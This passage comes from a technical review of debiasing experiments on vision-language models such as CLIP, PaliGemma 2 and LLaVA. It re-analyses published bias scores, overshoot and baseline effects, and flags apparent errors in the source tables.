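The three scores that started lowest at least doubled, and the others fell slightly or stayed the same. For each attribute, the two kinds of caption ended with similar scores, as if training had moved the skew to a set level regardless of where it started. But this is one failed training run of one model, and it compares captions rather than models.

### Prompt Array, SANER and the size of the update

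Berg and colleagues normally train only two vectors placed before CLIP's text query, a method called Prompt Array. To see how much of the model to train, they applied their adversarial objective to CLIP ViT-B/16 in several ways, without the usual training on image-text matching. All versions started with a gender MaxSkew of 0.233 on FairFace.

| What they trained | MaxSkew after | Image search recall (86.1% before) |
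|---|---|---|
| Two prompt vectors | 0.073 | 64.2% |
| Projection layers | 0.642 | 62.3% |
| Text encoder | 0.691 | 67.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.688 | 18.6% |

A score of 0.691 is almost the maximum for two groups, so training the text encoder produced results in which almost everyone had the same gender. The model may have defeated the adversary by reversing the pattern the adversary relied on. The adversary would then learn the new pattern, and the model would reverse it again, perhaps more strongly. Every row has the same baseline, so the choice of weights to train can by itself turn a 69% reduction in the score into a near-tripling.

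Hirota and colleagues trained SANER, a small network placed after the text encoder, for five passes over 170,624 captioned photographs, with extra loss terms to keep the text vectors near their original values and matched to their images. They compared it with Prompt Array on the same version of CLIP, using adjectives, occupations and activities as queries on FairFace and PATA. The six baseline bias scores ranged from 0.107 to 0.337. SANER reduced each by 49% to 69%, with the largest percentage reduction at the lowest baseline. These reductions are close to proportional to the original bias, and a proportional correction would not raise bias in a model that had little.

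Prompt Array lowered five of the six baseline bias scores by 5% to 46%, but raised the sixth, for activities on FairFace, from 0.195 to 0.200. Berg and colleagues trained it on only ten adjectives, such as "smart" and "criminal", which may explain why it transferred poorly to activities.

### The same two methods on four OpenCLIP models

OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, trained on the public LAION collections of web images. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) measured bias in two sizes of CLIP and in four OpenCLIP models, one for each combination of two encoder sizes and two amounts of training data (400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs). They applied Prompt Array and SANER only to the OpenCLIP models. They trained Prompt Array for three passes over 90,000 FairFace images and 90,000 LAION images, and SANER for five passes over a set of captioned photographs.

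The models labelled the people in FairFace and PATA. One test offered crime-related and non-human descriptions, and two others offered adjectives for communion (roughly, warmth) and agency (roughly, competence and drive). The score is also called Max Skew, but it is a relative gap, not the logarithm used elsewhere. A score of 0.5 means a model applies a label 50% more often to one group than to another, and 4 means five times as often. For race, the score is the average gap over all pairs of groups.

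The first table gives the results for gender as before → Prompt Array / SANER, with every rise in bold.

| Images | Model | Crime | Communion | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | B/32, 400M | 0.45 → **0.71** / 0.21 | 0.50 → **0.52** / **0.82** | 0.02 → **0.03** / **0.11** |
| FairFace | B/32, 2B | 1.07 → **1.12** / **1.89** | 0.34 → 0.33 / 0.27 | 0.09 → 0.09 / 0.05 |
| FairFace | L/14, 400M | 2.18 → **2.23** / **2.84** | 0.84 → 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.35 → 0.34 / **0.43** |
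| FairFace | L/14, 2B | 2.65 → 1.96 / 1.92 | 0.63 → 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.36 → 0.36 / **0.45** |
| PATA | B/32, 400M | 1.86 → 1.78 / 1.21 | 0.31 → 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.07 → 0.02 / 0.05 |
| PATA | B/32, 2B | 1.98 → 1.12 / 1.50 | 0.06 → 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 → 0.07 / 0.01 |
| PATA | L/14, 400M | 3.10 → 2.28 / **3.70** | 0.05 → 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.22 / 0.25 |
| PATA | L/14, 2B | 1.24 → 1.07 / **1.26** | 0.36 → 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.12 → **0.13** / **0.18** |

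The second gives the results for race in the same form.

| Images | Model | Crime | Communion | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | B/32, 400M | 1.64 → 1.51 / 1.49 | 0.37 → **0.46** / **0.70** | 0.08 → **0.09** / **0.15** |
| FairFace | B/32, 2B | 1.30 → **1.51** / 0.90 | 0.22 → **0.24** / 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.04 / **0.11** |
| FairFace | L/14, 400M | 2.76 → 2.14 / 1.85 | 0.34 → **0.37** / 0.34 | 0.21 → 0.19 / 0.18 |
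| FairFace | L/14, 2B | 4.02 → **6.64** / 2.93 | 0.40 → 0.36 / 0.39 | 0.18 → **0.20** / **0.25** |
| PATA | B/32, 400M | 0.69 → **0.93** / **1.05** | 0.19 → **0.38** / **0.25** | 0.11 → **0.31** / **0.29** |
| PATA | B/32, 2B | 1.34 → **1.66** / **1.41** | 0.35 → 0.19 / 0.33 | 0.13 → **0.22** / **0.19** |
| PATA | L/14, 400M | 2.18 → **2.21** / 1.84 | 0.31 → **0.47** / **0.43** | 0.11 → **0.13** / **0.13** |
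| PATA | L/14, 2B | 4.64 → **5.33** / **5.00** | 0.22 → **0.25** / 0.20 | 0.13 → 0.11 / 0.13 |

Bias rose in 44 of the 96 results, 15 for gender and 29 for race. Al Sahili and colleagues describe some of the changes on agency as overshoot, but their score measures only the size of the gap, not its direction, so overshoot can't be confirmed from it. They report no repeated training runs, and many of the rises are only a few hundredths.

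A relative gap also does not measure how often a model uses a label. On FairFace, the small model trained on 400 million pairs gave a negative agency label to 2% of portraits before debiasing and 77% after Prompt Array, but its gender gap on agency rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. The 77% needs checking because the large model has the same figure to two decimal places.

### Size, training data and baseline

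Encoder size seems to matter less than the attribute and the method. Al Sahili and colleagues suggest that larger models are more likely to over-correct on gender, but under their two trained methods gender bias rose about as often in the large encoder (8 of 24 results) as in the small one (7 of 24). Racial bias rose more often in the small encoder, with 17 rises against 12. In the DeAR experiment, only the large encoder got worse, and only on age.

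Training data made a modest difference. Bias rose in 25 of 48 results for models trained on 400 million pairs and in 19 of 48 for those trained on 2 billion, and all of that difference came from the small encoder. Howard and colleagues' three models differ in architecture as well as data, so we can't separate the effects of the two from their results.

The crime scores are several times higher than the others, so a fair comparison needs baselines to be ranked separately within each of the six tests. Bias rose in 24 of the 48 results with lower baselines and in 20 of the 48 with higher ones. This difference could easily be chance, especially as an unusually low score tends to rise when anything disturbs the model's predictions. The lowest baseline, 0.02 for gender and agency, rose to 0.11 with SANER, but gender and communion scores of 0.05 and 0.06 fell with both methods. The largest rise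 in points started from a baseline of 4.02.

Trained debiasing often makes contrastive models more biased on some test, but a low baseline is at best a weak predictor of when this happens. The better evidence that the baseline matters comes from FLAVA's signed gender bias and the DeAR run that never settled. In both, training seems to have moved high and low starting values towards the same level.

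## CLIP and PaliGemma 2: fine-tuning the image side and the text side

Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, applied the same debiasing methods to a contrastive model, CLIP ViT-B/32, and a generative one, PaliGemma 2. They wanted to know whether each model's gender bias comes mainly from its image side or its text side. For each method, they trained each side with the other frozen, then trained both together.

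In CLIP, the image side and the text side are both encoders. In PaliGemma 2, an image encoder of about 0.4 billion parameters feeds the language model Gemma 2 (*PaliGemma 2*, 2024). Kavuri and colleagues call Gemma 2 a text encoder, but it is the part that generates the answers. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach and colleagues fine-tuned only the language model.

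### Accuracy and the gender gap

Like Howard and colleagues, Kavuri and colleagues tested their models on *VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023), a set of photographs covering 23 occupations. In 230 of the photographs, one person appears with an object, and the model chooses between captions such as "the doctor and his stethoscope" and "the doctor and her stethoscope". The other 460 show two people, such as a doctor and a patient, so the model also has to identify which one is the doctor. In both groups, half of the people in the named occupation are men and half are women.

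Accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model picks the right gender, and the gender gap is the difference between its accuracy for men and for women. Kavuri and colleagues report only the size of the gap. Hall and colleagues keep the sign by subtracting women's accuracy from men's, so a negative gap means that the model makes more mistakes about men. (The signed bias that Xiang and colleagues used compares error rates, so its signs are the other way round.)

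When a model must choose between two answers, the signed gap equals 2s − 1, where s is the share of masculine answers, so a gap of −0.30 means 35% of answers are masculine. The gap therefore measures a general lean towards one gender and can miss stereotypes about particular jobs. A model that ignored the pictures and called every engineer "he" and every nurse "she" could have a gap of zero, though it would be right only half the time.

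Average accuracy, a, also limits the gap, which can't exceed the smaller of 2a and 2(1 − a). The limit is 0.12 whether a model is right 94% of the time or 6% of the time. So training can close the gap by making a model nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

### The three methods

All three methods use CelebA-Dialog, a collection of celebrity photographs with captions and ratings for fringe, glasses, beard, smile and age. Kavuri and colleagues took each person's gender from words in the caption, such as "she" or "gentleman". They used the ratings to label each picture as fitting or defying a stereotype about men's or women's faces. VisoGender, by contrast, deals with stereotypes about jobs.

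Counterfactual data augmentation usually adds a gender-swapped copy of each example. Here, the researchers instead fine-tuned only on the pictures they had labelled anti-stereotypical. This one-sided training could in principle push a nearly neutral model into the opposite bias.

The task-vector method works by subtraction. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of CLIP on stereotypical pictures and subtracted the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference, ΔW, should represent what the copy learned from the stereotypes, so they removed some of it from the original model:

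new weights = original weights − (1 − blend) × α × ΔW

A random search for high accuracy and a small gap gave α = 0.56 and blend = 0.78, which together remove about 12% of ΔW. This method was not applied to PaliGemma 2.

The third method, DAUDoS, selects training data by "degree of stereotypicality". The researchers ran some anti-stereotypical examples through the model and averaged the resulting vectors. They then ranked every example by its cosine similarity to that average and fine-tuned on about a third of them. High similarity should mean that an example is anti-stereotypical, but the paper describes the high-similarity examples it selects as the most stereotypical, so it is unclear which way this training should push a model.

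### Results for CLIP

The table gives accuracy for men and women, followed by the reported gap with its sign added. Bold marks gaps that are larger than before training.

| Method | Side trained | One person: men / women | Gap | Two people: men / women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.91 / 0.97 | −0.06 | 0.41 / 0.65 | −0.30 |
| Anti-stereotypical data | text | 0.91 / 0.97 | −0.05 | 0.48 / 0.65 | −0.17 |
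| | image | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.62 | −0.08 |
| | both | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.66 | −0.07 |
| Task vector | text | 0.17 / 0.75 | **−0.57** | 0.10 / 0.02 | +0.08 |
| | image | 0.63 / 0.23 | **+0.39** | 0.56 / 0.22 | **+0.33** |
| | both | 0.07 / 0.26 | **−0.19** | 0.30 / 0.01 | +0.29 |
| DAUDoS | text | 0.91 / 0.98 | **−0.07** | 0.38 / 0.75 | **−0.37** |
| | image | 0.94 / 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.46 / 0.74 | −0.29 |
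| | both | 0.93 / 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.44 / 0.78 | **−0.34** |

The two-person baseline seems to contain a misprint. Accuracies of 0.41 and 0.65 give a gap of 0.24 and an average of 0.53, but the paper reports 0.30 and 0.56. An accuracy of 0.71 for women, instead of 0.65, would match both reported figures.

Training on anti-stereotypical data reduced the gap in every case. The one-person gap started at 0.06, the lowest baseline in the study, and training the image encoder brought it to zero. But the one-person test is so easy that a capable model makes too few errors to show much of a gap. *debiaSAE* (2024) reports near-perfect accuracy on it for all but one of the models tested, and calls the original VisoGender insufficient for evaluating bias.

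Subtracting the task vectors cut average accuracy from 0.94 to between 0.17 and 0.46 on photographs of one person, and from 0.56 to between 0.06 and 0.39 on photographs of two. The model in the text-encoder row was wrong about 94% of the two-person photographs, so its gap of 0.08 isn't evidence of successful debiasing. If the test allowed only two answers, a model that couldn't recognise gender would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 0.06 suggests that the subtraction reversed the link between people's appearance and gendered words. The copy had trained on captions containing "he" and "she", so ΔW probably included gender recognition as well as stereotypes.

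Four of the six task-vector gaps changed direction, and two of those also grew. Those two count as both overshoot and backfire, but they are little evidence of how debiasing affects bias in a model that still works afterward.

DAUDoS increased three gaps, all in their original direction, so none overshot. When it trained both encoders, two-person accuracy rose for both men and women, and the gap widened only because women's accuracy rose more.

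### Results for PaliGemma 2

| Method | Side trained | One person: men / women | Gap | Two people: men / women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.46 / 0.79 | −0.33 | 0.45 / 0.90 | −0.45 |
| Anti-stereotypical data | text | 0.98 / 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.78 / 0.72 | +0.07 |
| | image | 0.39 / 0.42 | −0.03 | 0.47 / 0.65 | −0.18 |
| | both | 0.97 / 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.86 / 0.76 | +0.10 |
| DAUDoS | text | 0.99 / 0.90 | +0.09 | 0.87 / 0.65 | +0.23 |
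| | image | 0.67 / 0.48 | +0.19 | 0.80 / 0.50 | +0.30 |
| | both | 0.99 / 0.93 | +0.06 | 0.91 / 0.52 | +0.39 |

None of these gaps is larger in size than its baseline, but eight of the twelve changed direction. The biggest change came from using DAUDoS on both sides, which moved the two-person gap by 0.84, from −0.45 to +0.39. PaliGemma 2 was slightly less biased afterward only because its original gap was so large. The same change would have increased the bias of any model whose original gap was smaller than 0.42 in size.

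CLIP started below that, at 0.30, but the same method moved its gap by only 0.04, in the opposite direction. So the size of a correction in one model doesn't predict its size in another.

Much of the change in PaliGemma 2 may come from learning the task. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes the original version as a base model for others to adapt, and PaliGemma 2 has the same purpose. Before fine-tuning, PaliGemma 2's average accuracy with one person was 0.63. Training the text side on anti-stereotypical data raised that to 0.99 and cut the gap to 0.01. Training the image encoder cut the gap almost as far, to 0.03, but accuracy fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

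The paper's bar charts also disagree with its table. After DAUDoS, the table gives a two-person gap of 0.30 for the image encoder alone and 0.39 for both sides together. The charts give 0.47 for each, which would be a slight rise from 0.45. The PaliGemma 2 table also lists women before men, whereas the CLIP table lists men first. If only the baseline row were in the wrong order, the eight reversals would disappear.

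### Whether low baselines fared worse

| Model and test | Baseline gap | Gaps that grew | Excluding task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one person | 0.06 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| CLIP, two people | 0.30 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 6 |
| PaliGemma 2, one person | 0.33 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| PaliGemma 2, two people | 0.45 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Without the task vectors, which wrecked the model, increases in the gap are not over-represented at the lowest baseline. Including them makes the gap appear to grow more often where it started lower, because they account for three of the four increases at the lowest baseline. The fourth, from 0.06 to 0.07, amounts to about one photograph out of 115.

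All the increases in the tables are in CLIP, but CLIP differs from PaliGemma 2 in size, architecture and original training as well as in baseline bias. With only two models, we can't tell which of these differences explain the increases. Kavuri and colleagues also report no repeated runs or error bars.

Even the baselines are uncertain. When Hall and colleagues tested the same version of CLIP, they found a gap of −0.14 with one person and −0.27 with two. The two teams' measurements of the one-person gap differ by 0.08, which is more than any of the increases caused by DAUDoS. VisoGender stores only links to photographs, so some may have disappeared by 2025, and the teams may have worded the choices differently.

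### Which side carries the bias

Kavuri and colleagues assume that the side whose training reduces the gap most is the more biased one. They conclude that CLIP's bias is mainly in its image encoder and PaliGemma 2's mainly in its text side. Every comparison in the tables fits this pattern except those involving the task vectors. But the same pattern would appear if one side simply responded more strongly to training.

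Because CLIP's match score depends on both encoders, changing either one can correct a bias that comes from the other. On the two-person test, training on anti-stereotypical data reduced the original gap of 0.30 by 0.13 through the text encoder and by 0.22 through the image encoder. The reductions add up to 0.35, which is more than the original gap, so they can't be separate shares of the bias.

In PaliGemma 2, the text side is about five times as large as the image side, and Kavuri and colleagues suggest that this makes training the text side more effective. *PaliGemma 2* reports that larger models tend to need a lower learning rate when fine-tuned, so identical settings may update the larger side more strongly. A fairer comparison would train each side at several strengths and compare the gaps at equal accuracy.

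*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) looks for the bias more directly and identifies four of the 384 attention heads in a larger CLIP model's image encoder as likely sources of gender bias. When the researchers replaced the output of each of these four heads with its average over all images, the share of female doctors whom the model labelled as nurses fell from 78% to 55%, but the model also became worse at recognising nurses. Overall, bias fell only from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing random heads from the same layers had no effect. The image encoder therefore carries some of the bias, but the study didn't test the text encoder.

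Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, compared the image and text sides of GLIP, a model that finds objects in pictures from a written list. Masking the people in the pictures reduced gender bias by 33% on one dataset and 13% on another, while replacing gendered words with "person" reduced it by 15% and 6%. This supports the idea that images contribute more to the bias than text does, at least in GLIP. But the researchers acknowledge that the text probably had less influence because it was little more than a list of objects.

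It is also risky to infer where bias is from where an intervention works. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*. They first swapped a layer's activations between prompts about men and prompts about women to measure how much the model's answers depended on it. They then weakened six of the layers one at a time and measured the change in a bias score. A middle layer of the language model had the second-largest effect in the swapping test, but weakening it changed the bias score by only 0.003. The first image layer had a little over half that effect, yet weakening it changed the score by 0.183. Even that change may not be real debiasing, since a model with less visual information may just answer "no" more often.

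## LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL: fine-tuning models that answer in text

LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL already follow instructions, unlike PaliGemma 2, so the effect of debiasing is easier to isolate in them. Girrbach and colleagues fine-tuned five models, and bias rose only in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had been the least biased.

### The experiment in which LLaVA-1.5-13B became more biased

The test covers 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations. A model's score in each category is the share of items with a significant gender gap (p < 0.001 in a t-test).

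The researchers trained on half of the traits, skills and occupations and tested on the other half. Besides full fine-tuning and LoRA, they tried prompt tuning and pruning. Prompt tuning learned 20 vectors and placed them before the image and the question. Pruning deleted the parts of the network that mattered most to the debiasing loss and least to general performance. The table averages the results over the five models. MMBench is a general test of image understanding.

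| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | Change in MMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | |
| Written instruction not to judge by appearance | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −11% |
| LoRA | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.38 | −10% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.29 | −24% |
| Prompt tuning | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 | −59% |
| Pruning 10% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −35% |
| Pruning 50% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 | −92% |

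Prompt tuning has the lowest bias scores, but it leaves the model unable to answer ordinary questions about pictures, so the model has little chance to show bias. Pruning is the only method the researchers tried at several strengths, and pruning more did not always reduce bias. The score for traits was 0.54 at 10% pruning, 0.62 at 20%, 0.52 at 30%, 0.30 at 40% and 0.42 at 50%.

Girrbach and colleagues show the results for individual models only in a bar chart, but their text gives an idea of each baseline.

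| Model | Size of language model | Occupations with a gender gap before | Bias after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13.0 billion | under 40% | **rose** with LoRA, and more with full fine-tuning |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 6.7 billion | among the lower scores | fell |
| MobileVLM-7B | 6.7 billion | 55% | fell |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 72% | fell |
| InternVL2-8B | 7.7 billion | over 80% | halved on traits, nearly gone on skills and occupations |

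We would expect this pattern if a strong correction harms weakly biased models. But LLaVA-1.5-13B was also the largest of the five models, and all five had the same learning rate, which may have been too high for it. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B has the same image encoder and a smaller version of the same language model, Vicuna. Its baseline bias was also low, yet its bias fell after fine-tuning. If the test occupations were typical, the five-model average baseline of 0.56 implies that these two models averaged no more than about 0.37.

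It's also unclear whether LLaVA-1.5-13B overshot, since the researchers don't report which gender it favoured after training. Even LoRA, the milder of the two methods, increased the model's bias, so either LoRA was still too strong or the correction went in the wrong direction from the start.

Some details of the training fit the first explanation. The researchers used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001, one example at a time, for up to 20,000 steps. Training ended early only if the loss stayed below 0.05 for ten steps in a row. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 for both men and women has no gender gap but a loss of 0.8, so a weakly biased model could get as much training as a strongly biased one. But plain gradient descent doesn't normalise its steps as Adam does, so normalised steps can't be the cause.

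The rise could even be a side effect of counting significant gaps. Training pushes every answer towards 0.5, so answers should vary less from picture to picture, and a t-test can then detect smaller gaps. With 500 pictures of men and 500 of women, a gap of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a t-value of about 1.6, which is not significant. If training halves the gap to 0.01 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.03, the t-value rises to about 5.3, which is significant, so the score now counts the smaller gap as bias. This would affect the least biased model most, because it has the most non-significant gaps that could become significant. The average size of the gaps before and after training would show whether this happened.

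The test is also coarse. With about ten traits and 20 occupations in the test half, a single trait moves a model's score by 0.10 and a single occupation by 0.05. The researchers report no repeated training runs.

Two models that the researchers did not debias would have been a better test of whether debiasing raises bias in models that had little. According to an appendix, MobileVLM-1.7B had a significant gap on only about 15% of traits, although the main text gives a figure of more than 65% for all 22 models. LLaVA-RLHF-7B had a gap on only 10% of skills.

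### Four models and balanced images

Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, fine-tuned LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B, Qwen-VL-7B and Bunny-8B. They generated 60,000 pictures of people for 18 concepts, such as "compassionate", "weapon user" and "good student", balanced by gender, age and race within each concept. Given a picture, a model picks the concept from a list. Their own method weights the training by each model's measured bias, but they also test plain fine-tuning on balanced data as a comparison, and that comparison is more relevant here.

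The researchers adapt MaxSkew to this task by comparing a group's share of the pictures that the model labels with a concept to the group's share of the pictures that really show it. MaxSkew@C is this skew for the most over-represented group, averaged over all concepts. MinSkew@C is the same average for the most under-represented group, so it is zero or negative. Both are zero for a model that labels every picture correctly, so a model can improve its scores just by getting better at the task.

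The table gives both scores before and after plain fine-tuning on the new pictures, with the one rise in bold.

| Model | Score | SocialCounterfactuals | FairFace | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Max | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.65 → 0.49 | 1.48 → 0.81 |
| | Min | −2.06 → −0.47 | −2.88 → −1.02 | −1.62 → −0.71 |
| LLaVA-13B | Max | 0.38 → **0.41** | 0.59 → 0.41 | 0.54 → 0.46 |
| | Min | −2.57 → −0.47 | −3.36 → −1.31 | −1.67 → −1.51 |
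| Qwen-VL-7B | Max | 0.60 → 0.40 | 0.85 → 0.69 | 1.10 → 1.02 |
| | Min | −0.61 → −0.28 | −1.63 → −1.39 | −1.51 → −0.82 |
| Bunny-8B | Max | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.42 | 1.42 → 0.90 |
| | Min | −0.43 → −0.42 | −1.14 → −1.00 | −1.58 → −0.82 |

Bias fell in 23 of the 24 results. The exception was the MaxSkew of LLaVA-13B, which was the lowest in the table before training. Judging by its general benchmark scores in the paper, this model is probably LLaVA-1.5-13B again. But it was not weakly biased on the test as a whole. Before training, its most over-represented groups had roughly 46% more than their fair share, and its most under-represented groups had only about 8% of theirs. Training raised the first figure to 50% and the second to 62%, so under-representation shrank much more than over-representation grew.

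The rise in bias also depended on the training pictures. *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* repeats the training with other sets of pictures in its supplement. These are the MaxSkew results on SocialCounterfactuals, where the two LLaVA models had the lowest baselines in the study.

| Training pictures | LLaVA-13B (0.38 before) | LLaVA-7B (0.40 before) |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 concepts | **0.41** | 0.36 |
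| Personality only | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Responsibility only | 0.29 | **0.66** |
| Education only | 0.29 | **0.53** |
| SocialCounterfactuals | 0.33 | 0.40 |

LLaVA-13B became less biased with four of the five sets. LLaVA-7B, which did well with the full set, became much more biased with two of the smaller ones. In the worst case, its most over-represented groups went from about 49% to 94% above their fair share. A low baseline may make such increases in bias possible, but the choice of training data seems to determine whether they happen.

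Across all the training sets, models and tests, bias rose in 16 of 168 results. The five rises in MaxSkew seem to support the idea that debiasing raises bias in models that had little, since all five started from baselines below 0.65, which account for 40 of the 84 MaxSkew results. MinSkew shows the opposite pattern, as none of its 11 rises was among the 22 results with the smallest baselines. The largest increase in bias on MinSkew was for Qwen-VL on FairFace, where the model was already strongly biased. Training on the responsibility pictures took its MinSkew from −1.63 to −3.47, which means the most under-represented groups fell from about 20% of their fair share to 3%.

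Poor transfer to new pictures could also explain the MaxSkew pattern. All five rises occurred on SocialCounterfactuals or FairFace, after training on different pictures, and these two tests also supply most of the low MaxSkew baselines. A correction that transfers poorly would therefore produce more rises at low baselines, even if the baseline itself had no effect.

The researchers saw little sign of overshoot when they raised the learning rate. MinSkew on FairFace moved steadily towards zero. For Bunny, a fiftyfold increase took it from −1.07 to −0.86, while accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, fell from 65% to 41%. So the model's general ability fell sharply before its bias correction went too far. However, Bunny's bias was not especially low to begin with (its baseline MinSkew was −1.14), and a weakly biased model might have overshot sooner.

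At the learning rates Cheng and colleagues finally chose, plain fine-tuning on the new pictures changed every general benchmark score by less than a point, whereas full fine-tuning by Girrbach and colleagues cut the average MMBench score by 24%. The gentler fine-tuning, along with balanced data, may be why LLaVA-13B mostly improved here. Stable benchmark scores don't guarantee a small change in bias, though. Xiang and colleagues found that examples of one gender in the prompt shifted bias substantially while the usual measures of caption quality stayed the same.

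The supplement also compares ways to train LLaVA-7B, which had a MaxSkew of 1.48 on the new pictures before fine-tuning. Training only the language part lowered it to 0.98, training only the visual part to 1.00, and training everything to 0.81. LoRA lowered it to 0.99. Training either part alone had almost the same effect, unlike in PaliGemma 2, where training the language part had most of the effect.

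### Training models to give neutral answers

In *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as which gender is likely to do a better job as a computer scientist. The options included "male", "female" and neutral answers such as "both" and "equal". A model's fairness score is the share of questions it answers neutrally, so here a higher score is better.

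They compared ordinary LoRA fine-tuning with a version of DPO, also trained with LoRA. In the DPO examples, the preferred answer was neutral and the rejected one named a group. This rewards neutrality instead of the anti-stereotype, so extra training should not turn a preference for men into one for women. A second loss pulls the probabilities of the two groups towards an even split.

The table lists the models from fairest to least fair on average, with fairness scores written as before → LoRA / DPO. Bold marks scores that got worse. PAIRS is a set of matched pictures of people who differ in gender or race.

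| Model | PAIRS, race | PAIRS, gender | SocialCounterfactuals, race | SocialCounterfactuals, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.73 → **0.70** / 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.79 → 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.77 → 0.80 / 0.83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.68 → **0.66** / 0.68 | 0.77 → **0.68** / **0.70** | 0.74 → **0.71** / **0.71** | 0.80 → **0.79** / **0.78** |
| InternVL-2.5 7B | 0.71 → **0.69** / 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.78 → 0.79 / 0.85 |
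| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.68 → **0.66** / 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.72 → 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.76 / 0.76 |
| InternVL-2.5 2B | 0.67 → **0.65** / 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.71 → 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.76 / 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.63 → 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.68 → 0.70 / 0.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.45 → 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.55 → 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.55 → 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.58 / 0.60 |
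| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.48 → 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.50 → 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.56 / 0.63 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.48 → **0.46** / 0.49 | 0.51 → 0.53 / **0.50** | 0.52 → 0.56 / **0.51** | 0.55 → 0.59 / 0.58 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.39 → 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.41 → 0.46 / 0.51 | 0.41 → 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.45 → 0.49 / 0.53 |

The table leaves out an eleventh model, BLIP-2, because its four baseline scores are identical to those of LLaVA-1.5-13B, which may be a copying error.

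DPO improved all four scores for InternVL-2.5 at both sizes, even though these models started out fairer than most. LLaVA-NeXT-13B had the highest baseline on both gender tests, but seven of its eight results were worse after training. Its largest drop, from 0.77 to 0.68, amounts to about 16 of 176 answers.

Fairness fell in 11 of 48 results for the six fairest models and in 3 of 32 for the other four. This fits the idea that training is riskier for weakly biased models, but the difference comes mainly from LLaVA-NeXT-13B. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was slightly fairer on average and improved in six of its eight results. All five drops after DPO were in the two LLaVA-NeXT models, and the smaller one started out among the most biased, so something about that model family may matter more than baseline bias.

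Many of the changes are also small. Lan and colleagues averaged five runs with different random seeds and reported standard deviations for some of the smaller models. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, these are 0.05 to 0.11, so its drops of 0.01 and 0.02 are within the variation between runs. For the larger models, Lan and colleagues reported only averages.

LLaVA-1.5-13B also appears in the experiment by Girrbach and colleagues, where it was the least biased of five models and became more biased after debiasing. Here it was one of the more biased models, and both kinds of training improved every score. So the model's size and architecture alone don't make debiasing increase bias. The different results could come from its different baselines on the two tests or from the different training.

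### Fairer answers with more skewed probabilities

Lan and colleagues also measured how unevenly each model divides its probability between the two groups, whether or not it gives a neutral answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an even split, which is 0 when the two groups are equally likely. The table shows the average over the four tests for the larger models.

| Model | Before | LoRA | DPO with the second loss |
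|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.114 | **0.208** | 0.039 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.194 | **0.212** | 0.103 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.215 | **0.234** | 0.157 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.230 | **0.306** | 0.205 |

LoRA increased the skew in all 16 individual results behind these averages. The largest average increase was in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which had the lowest baseline. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.114 corresponds to a split of about 73 to 27, and 0.208 to about 81 to 19. But LLaVA-1.5-13B had the highest baseline and the second-largest increase, so the size of the increase doesn't follow the baseline closely.

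Most of the fairness scores rose at the same time. A model can learn to answer "equal" more often while splitting the remaining probability less evenly between "male" and "female", because a neutral target doesn't control that split. The second loss does, and the skew fell in every model trained with it. This is consistent with the idea that the training loss should measure the gap it is meant to reduce. However, KL divergence doesn't indicate which gender a model favors, so it is unclear from these results whether LoRA strengthened the original preference or reversed it.

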